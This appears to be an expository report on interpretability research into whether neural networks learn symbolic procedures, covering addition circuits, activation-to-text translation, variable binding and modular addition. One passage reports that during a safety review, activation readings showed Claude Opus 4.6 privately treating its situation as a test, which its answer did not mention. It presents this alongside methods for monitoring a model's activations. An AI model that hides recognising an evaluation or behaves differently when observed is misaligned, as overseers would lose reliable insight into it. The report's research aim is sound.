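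An explanation can be both mechanistic and algorithmic. "Find the last digit and the rough size, then combine them" describes a procedure that the whole model follows, and "this unit combines 6 and 9" describes what one part contributes to it. The study needed both claims, because the school method is also a procedure, and only examining the parts could show that the model does not use it. Requiring an explanation to match a network layer by layer is stricter than what Marr required, because the same step of an algorithm may take three layers in one network and one in another.

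Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which interpretability tries to recover, whereas Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition. The views are still fairly close, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on what that person wants to do and already understands. But if Méloux and colleagues find two algorithms that fit a network perfectly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi should conclude that at least one is unfaithful, while Williams and colleagues could keep both if both were useful. The stricter view seems right for the addition study. The school method and the parallel paths make different predictions about what happens when one suppresses the units for "ends in 6", so at least one of them makes a false prediction, even if it is useful for some purpose.

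### Translating activity into text

By December 2026, the group that had traced the addition circuit no longer aimed mainly for complete accounts of this kind. Lindsey wrote that the group now gave more weight to research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

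Anthropic made the change for practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less about how they reach their decisions. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop ways to monitor a model's activations directly. When a model does something harmful, investigators also want to know what it was "thinking".

The natural language autoencoders described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate activations into text, which is one way to inspect them. They produced descriptions of a user's likely gender or occupation from activity in Claude models. During the safety review of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, which its answer did not mention. The researchers checked these cases by other methods.

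Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, produces words instead of full sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Researchers average many such tables to get a fixed way of reading the vectors in a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

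These translations redescribe a model's activity in English, so they do not belong to a lower level of mechanism than the activity itself. An autoencoder of this kind translates a whole activation vector without dividing it into parts or describing how those parts interact. The vector is part of the model's state at one token and one layer, so it may be a component in what the model does. A translation such as "this vector represents a city in Texas" describes that component as a whole, not anything inside it.

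The translations are closer to Marr's second level, but they cover only the representations and not the algorithm, because each describes a single moment. Translations from successive layers might suggest a procedure if they read "Dallas", then "Texas", then "Austin", but they would not show that the model used each representation to produce the next.

An experiment could test whether the model uses what the English description mentions, which accurate reconstruction alone cannot show. A researcher could change "Texas" to "California" in the description, rebuild the vector from the new text, put it back into the model and see whether the answer became "Sacramento". This would be a form of patching in which the researcher chooses the change by editing a sentence.

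Even a good translation of a vector would not show the researcher how the model uses it. For the vector at the equals sign in "36+59=", the translation might be "the sum is near 92 and ends in 5". The researcher would still have to find the parts of the model involved and interfere with them to discover that the model had worked out these two facts separately and had used a table of digit pairs to get the 5.

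## When a network is found to follow a symbolic procedure

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network implements a classical architecture if it has structured symbols and operations that respond to their structure. In 1988, people had designed almost all such networks to handle symbols. Researchers have since found what look like variables and rules in networks that acquired them through training.

To decide whether such a network merely implements a symbolic procedure, one needs to know how closely the procedure matches the network, and for which inputs. Column-by-column addition, for instance, matches the threshold adder exactly. One also needs to know which parts of the network carry out the procedure, and whether those parts explain anything the procedure leaves out, such as the network's mistakes.

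### Variables in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open language model Llama3-70B completes patterns of three words. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, as in "cup hat cup", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two finished examples and an unfinished one. After "cup hat cup, fog key fog, pen sun", the right answer is "pen". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model could not rely on words that often occur together. It was right 95% of the time. In 1999 Gary Marcus and others had used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

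Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three steps, each using a different group of attention heads. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within a finished example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example and make it the likely answer.

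To check that a head carries the role and not just the word, they used pairs of prompts like these:

- cup hat cup, fog key fog, pen sun
- hat cup cup, key fog fog, sun pen

The answer to both prompts is "pen", and their finished examples end in the same words, "cup" and "fog", but those words are As in the first prompt and Bs in the second. If a head carries only the word, copying its activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should treat the first prompt as an ABB pattern and favour "sun", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the activity of the early and middle heads did make the model favour "sun". Switching off more and more heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers did comparable damage only when almost all of them were off.

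The three steps describe the model only approximately. The outputs of the first two groups of heads depend mainly on a word's role, but also partly on the word itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. If so, the heads would explain a kind of error that the three steps do not, since none of the steps depends on which words the prompt contains. But the study does not test this. The researchers patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so what goes wrong in the other 5% remains unknown.

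### Following a chain of assignments

Errors are easier to trace in a small network. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to read short programs. In each program, sixteen lines set a letter equal to a digit or to an earlier letter, and the last line names the letter whose value the network must give. If a program contains b = 7, c = b and d = c, and the last line names d, the answer is 7. Finding it takes three steps. The training programs required up to four and included chains of assignments that were irrelevant to the answer. After training, the network was right more than 99.9% of the time.

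The researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain, say from 7 to 4, and recorded the network's activations. They patched these into the original run, one place at a time, to see where this changed the answer to 4. In many programs the digit travelled along the chain, from the "7" to the "b" in c = b, then to the "c" in d = c, and on to the end of the program. A few attention heads moved it, and one of them helped with both the second and third steps, as expected if the network applies the same operation repeatedly. Digits and letters also had their own directions in the activations. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the letter directions in 87%.

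"Follow the chain" describes the network well even outside its training. When the answer was not in the first two lines, accuracy stayed high on chains of up to 13 steps. The account of the network's parts is less complete. In four-step programs, the researchers lost track of the digit after the second link. The network also has only 12 layers, too few to follow 13 steps at one layer each, so it presumably has some way of combining steps.

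For some programs, though, the network uses a shortcut instead. Early in training, it learned to answer with the digit from one of the first two lines, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56% because long chains often began there. It later learned to follow chains but kept the shortcut for answers on line 1, and in those programs it moves the digit almost directly to the end. Both methods give the right answer on programs of the usual length. When Wu and colleagues tried programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy dropped sharply for answers on line 1 but stayed high for answers on later lines. Following the chain should work equally well in both cases, so only the shortcut explains the difference.

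The network made these errors because it was using a second procedure, which the researchers identified by examining the network's parts. Any correct account of the network's algorithm has to include that procedure. A classicist could treat the errors as Fodor and Pylyshyn treated boredom and forgetting, as effects of the machine on a sound program, but nothing interfered with the chain-following here.

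Pretrained language models may be similarly mixed. If a text says that Ann drinks tea and Bob drinks milk, a model could find Bob's drink by going to the second pair, going to the pair that contains "Bob", or following a pointer to "milk" itself. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models use all three methods, although earlier work emphasized the first.

### What the training data decide

In November 2026, Li and Webb asked in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* why some networks develop such mechanisms and others do not. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then computed the average difference in activity between the two patterns at the third word of the example, and added it to or subtracted it from the activity in new prompts. The flip rate is how often this change made a network give the answer that the other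 rule requires.

The flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and reached 100% with 100,000. It was 5% in networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the 100-word vocabulary, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

Some networks with low flip rates still answered new prompts correctly. To see what such networks had learned, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which some words were always As and others always Bs, then reversed the roles in the test. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed, but those with a vocabulary of 100 failed, apparently because they had learned facts about the words instead of the rule.

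The design of the network mattered far less. Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long to train as a transformer. A high flip rate shows that a network keeps a record of which of two rules applies, independently of the words, and uses it. This falls short of a full symbolic mechanism, in which symbols can be made of other symbols.

Li and Webb's transformers also reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. To apply the rule, they rotated the activation vector at the end of the prompt, which moved the right word into the directions that determine the output. The description "work out the rule, then apply it" therefore fits both Llama and the small transformers, but "predict a variable, then look up its value" fits only Llama.

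### Moving an adjective

Fodor and Pylyshyn's favourite examples involve sentences, where a network has to represent who does what to whom. In 1990, Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as a way to do this. Each word and each role has a vector. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a small table, and the sum of these tables represents the whole sentence.

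Suppose the vector for John is (1, 0), for Mary (0, 1), for the one who loves (1, 0) and for the one who is loved (0, 1). Putting words in rows and roles in columns gives:

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Simply adding the vectors for the words would give the same result for both sentences.

Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary training produces the same structure. They fitted sums of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the model's own vectors for the input with the fitted sums at every layer, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage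 points.

They could also edit one piece of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it back as an adjective of the subject. The model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time when the task was to change a sentence's tense. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

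This is good evidence for constituents in something close to the classical sense, because "polite" makes the same kind of contribution in either position, and what the model does next depends on the position. They are not separate pieces of the network, since each edit changes every number in a vector. But Fodor and Pylyshyn left open what physical relation must hold when one symbol is part of another, so being one term in a vector sum could qualify.

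The fitted sums describe the model's representations but not its procedure. McCoy and colleagues do not explain how the model builds these representations or what later layers do with them. They also had to propose the roles themselves, and on each of the six tasks the sums worked best with roles designed for that task.

McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's *limitivism*, the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realize them only approximately. They reject the claims that networks make symbols unnecessary and that successful networks simply implement symbol systems. One of their reasons for favoring limitivism is that the edits did not always work. This is weak evidence, because an edit can also fail if the researchers' description is slightly wrong, and the model makes mistakes even without edits (it got 76% of the logic problems right).

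McCoy and colleagues have better evidence from a decoder that they trained to reconstruct complicated sentences from the model's vector at the full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% with the fitted sums, although it had never seen the sums in training. They conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that the sums contain exactly. The comparison favours the sums somewhat, because computing them from the actual words could restore information that the model had partly lost. The result supports the claim that the model's structure is approximate, but it does not show whether the departures from the exact structure are useful to the model or only noise.

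### One way to add around a clock, or two?

So far, "the procedure" has meant whatever description the researchers proposed. Modular addition shows why the choice of description matters. In modular addition, counting starts again from zero at some number *n*, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks that learn it tend to arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) documents this pattern across many studies.

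In 2023 Neel Nanda and others concluded that a small transformer adds angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. To compute the new position from the old ones, the network has to multiply, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They called the first method Clock and the second Pizza, because the second uses the inside of the circle. The network averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. The point midway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. For any two numbers that add up to 2, the midpoint lies on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. This requires no multiplication, only something like an absolute value to treat both ends of the line as the same.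 But the method gives no answer for numbers opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Multiplying and averaging are different steps, so by this standard the networks had learned two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. Since 12 is 3 × 4, one can find 9 + 5 on a clock from remainders. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the hour must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the hour must be 2, 6 or 10. The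 answer is 2, the only hour on both lists.

A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar. The neurons for each circle favour a range of answers that are neighbours on that circle, and only the right answer does well on all of them. In their model, the score of a candidate answer *c* is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*f*(*c* − *a* − *b*)/*n*),

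where each circle has its own frequency *f*, the number of places it puts between one number and the next. For 9 + 5 on a clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1 on every circle. The wrong answer 3 scores 0.87 on the ordinary circle, where it is next to 2. On a circle that puts five places between consecutive numbers, it scores −0.87. With both circles, 2 has a total of 2 and 3 has a total of 0. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and trained networks used roughly that many.

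McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures. Clock and Pizza are the same when described this abstractly, but differ when described in more detail. The claim that they are the same and the claim that they differ also concern different levels of mechanism. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what a circuit does with one circle, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it for how the whole network combines the circles. Two networks could therefore follow the same overall procedure while their components work differently.

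McCracken and colleagues place the solution their networks share at Marr's computational level. In this report's terms, it belongs to the algorithmic level, because it specifies how the networks add and not just that they do. Rumelhart and McClelland's suggestion that the algorithmic level might need many sublevels fits this case well.

Whether two networks follow the same procedure does not depend only on how finely they are described, however. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In the one that supposedly used Clock, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed a disc, as they did in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the two networks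 worked in the same way even at the finer grain, and the 2023 distinction between them was mistaken. Other networks may still differ, since one that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut shape.

### The classicist's reading and the connectionist's

A classicist can welcome most of these results. Nobody gave the networks variables, but the ones that learned to apply a rule to unfamiliar words developed something like variables. The ones that learned only facts about words failed when the words changed roles. Yang and colleagues say their findings can count as vindicating the claim that human cognitive abilities require some form of symbol processing.

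A connectionist can point out that these symbols came from learning and that the networks realize them imperfectly. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) place symbolic systems mainly at Marr's computational level. On their view, logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, and networks better explain how they solve them. They argue that productive and systematic behaviour is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, because networks now show it too. Supporters of symbols at that level would need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce the behaviour by implementing symbolic systems.

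The experiments on Llama and GPT-OSS, which included two of the five people who made this argument, McCoy and Webb, as researchers, provide some of that understanding. The results make it harder to argue that symbols have no place at the algorithmic level. The methods also avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps, because the edits to GPT-OSS, for example, add and subtract vectors by a fixed formula. Such methods could miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained language model.

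Removing the leftover information about particular words from Llama's symbol abstraction heads could help decide between the readings. If the model then followed rules at least as well as before, the leftover information would be noise, and the classicist could leave it out of the theory of cognition. If the model got worse at ordinary reasoning and language, the information would serve a useful function that the symbolic procedure omits. McCoy and colleagues think departures from exact symbols may help networks combine rules with statistics, but they have not shown this.

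Another test is whether a network can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar role. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said a theory of the mind must rule out this kind of failure. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in their training. Such a network would have symbols without being systematic, and a classicist could fairly say that it does not implement a classical architecture.

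If varied training removes such failures, connectionists can begin to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds are systematic. Li and Webb's results give this answer some support, because networks of the same design followed the rule or failed to, depending on the training data. The explanation would work for people only if children's experience is varied enough to have the same effect. Language models are poor evidence about children, since they learn from far more text than any child hears, much of it computer code and other material that already follows explicit rules.
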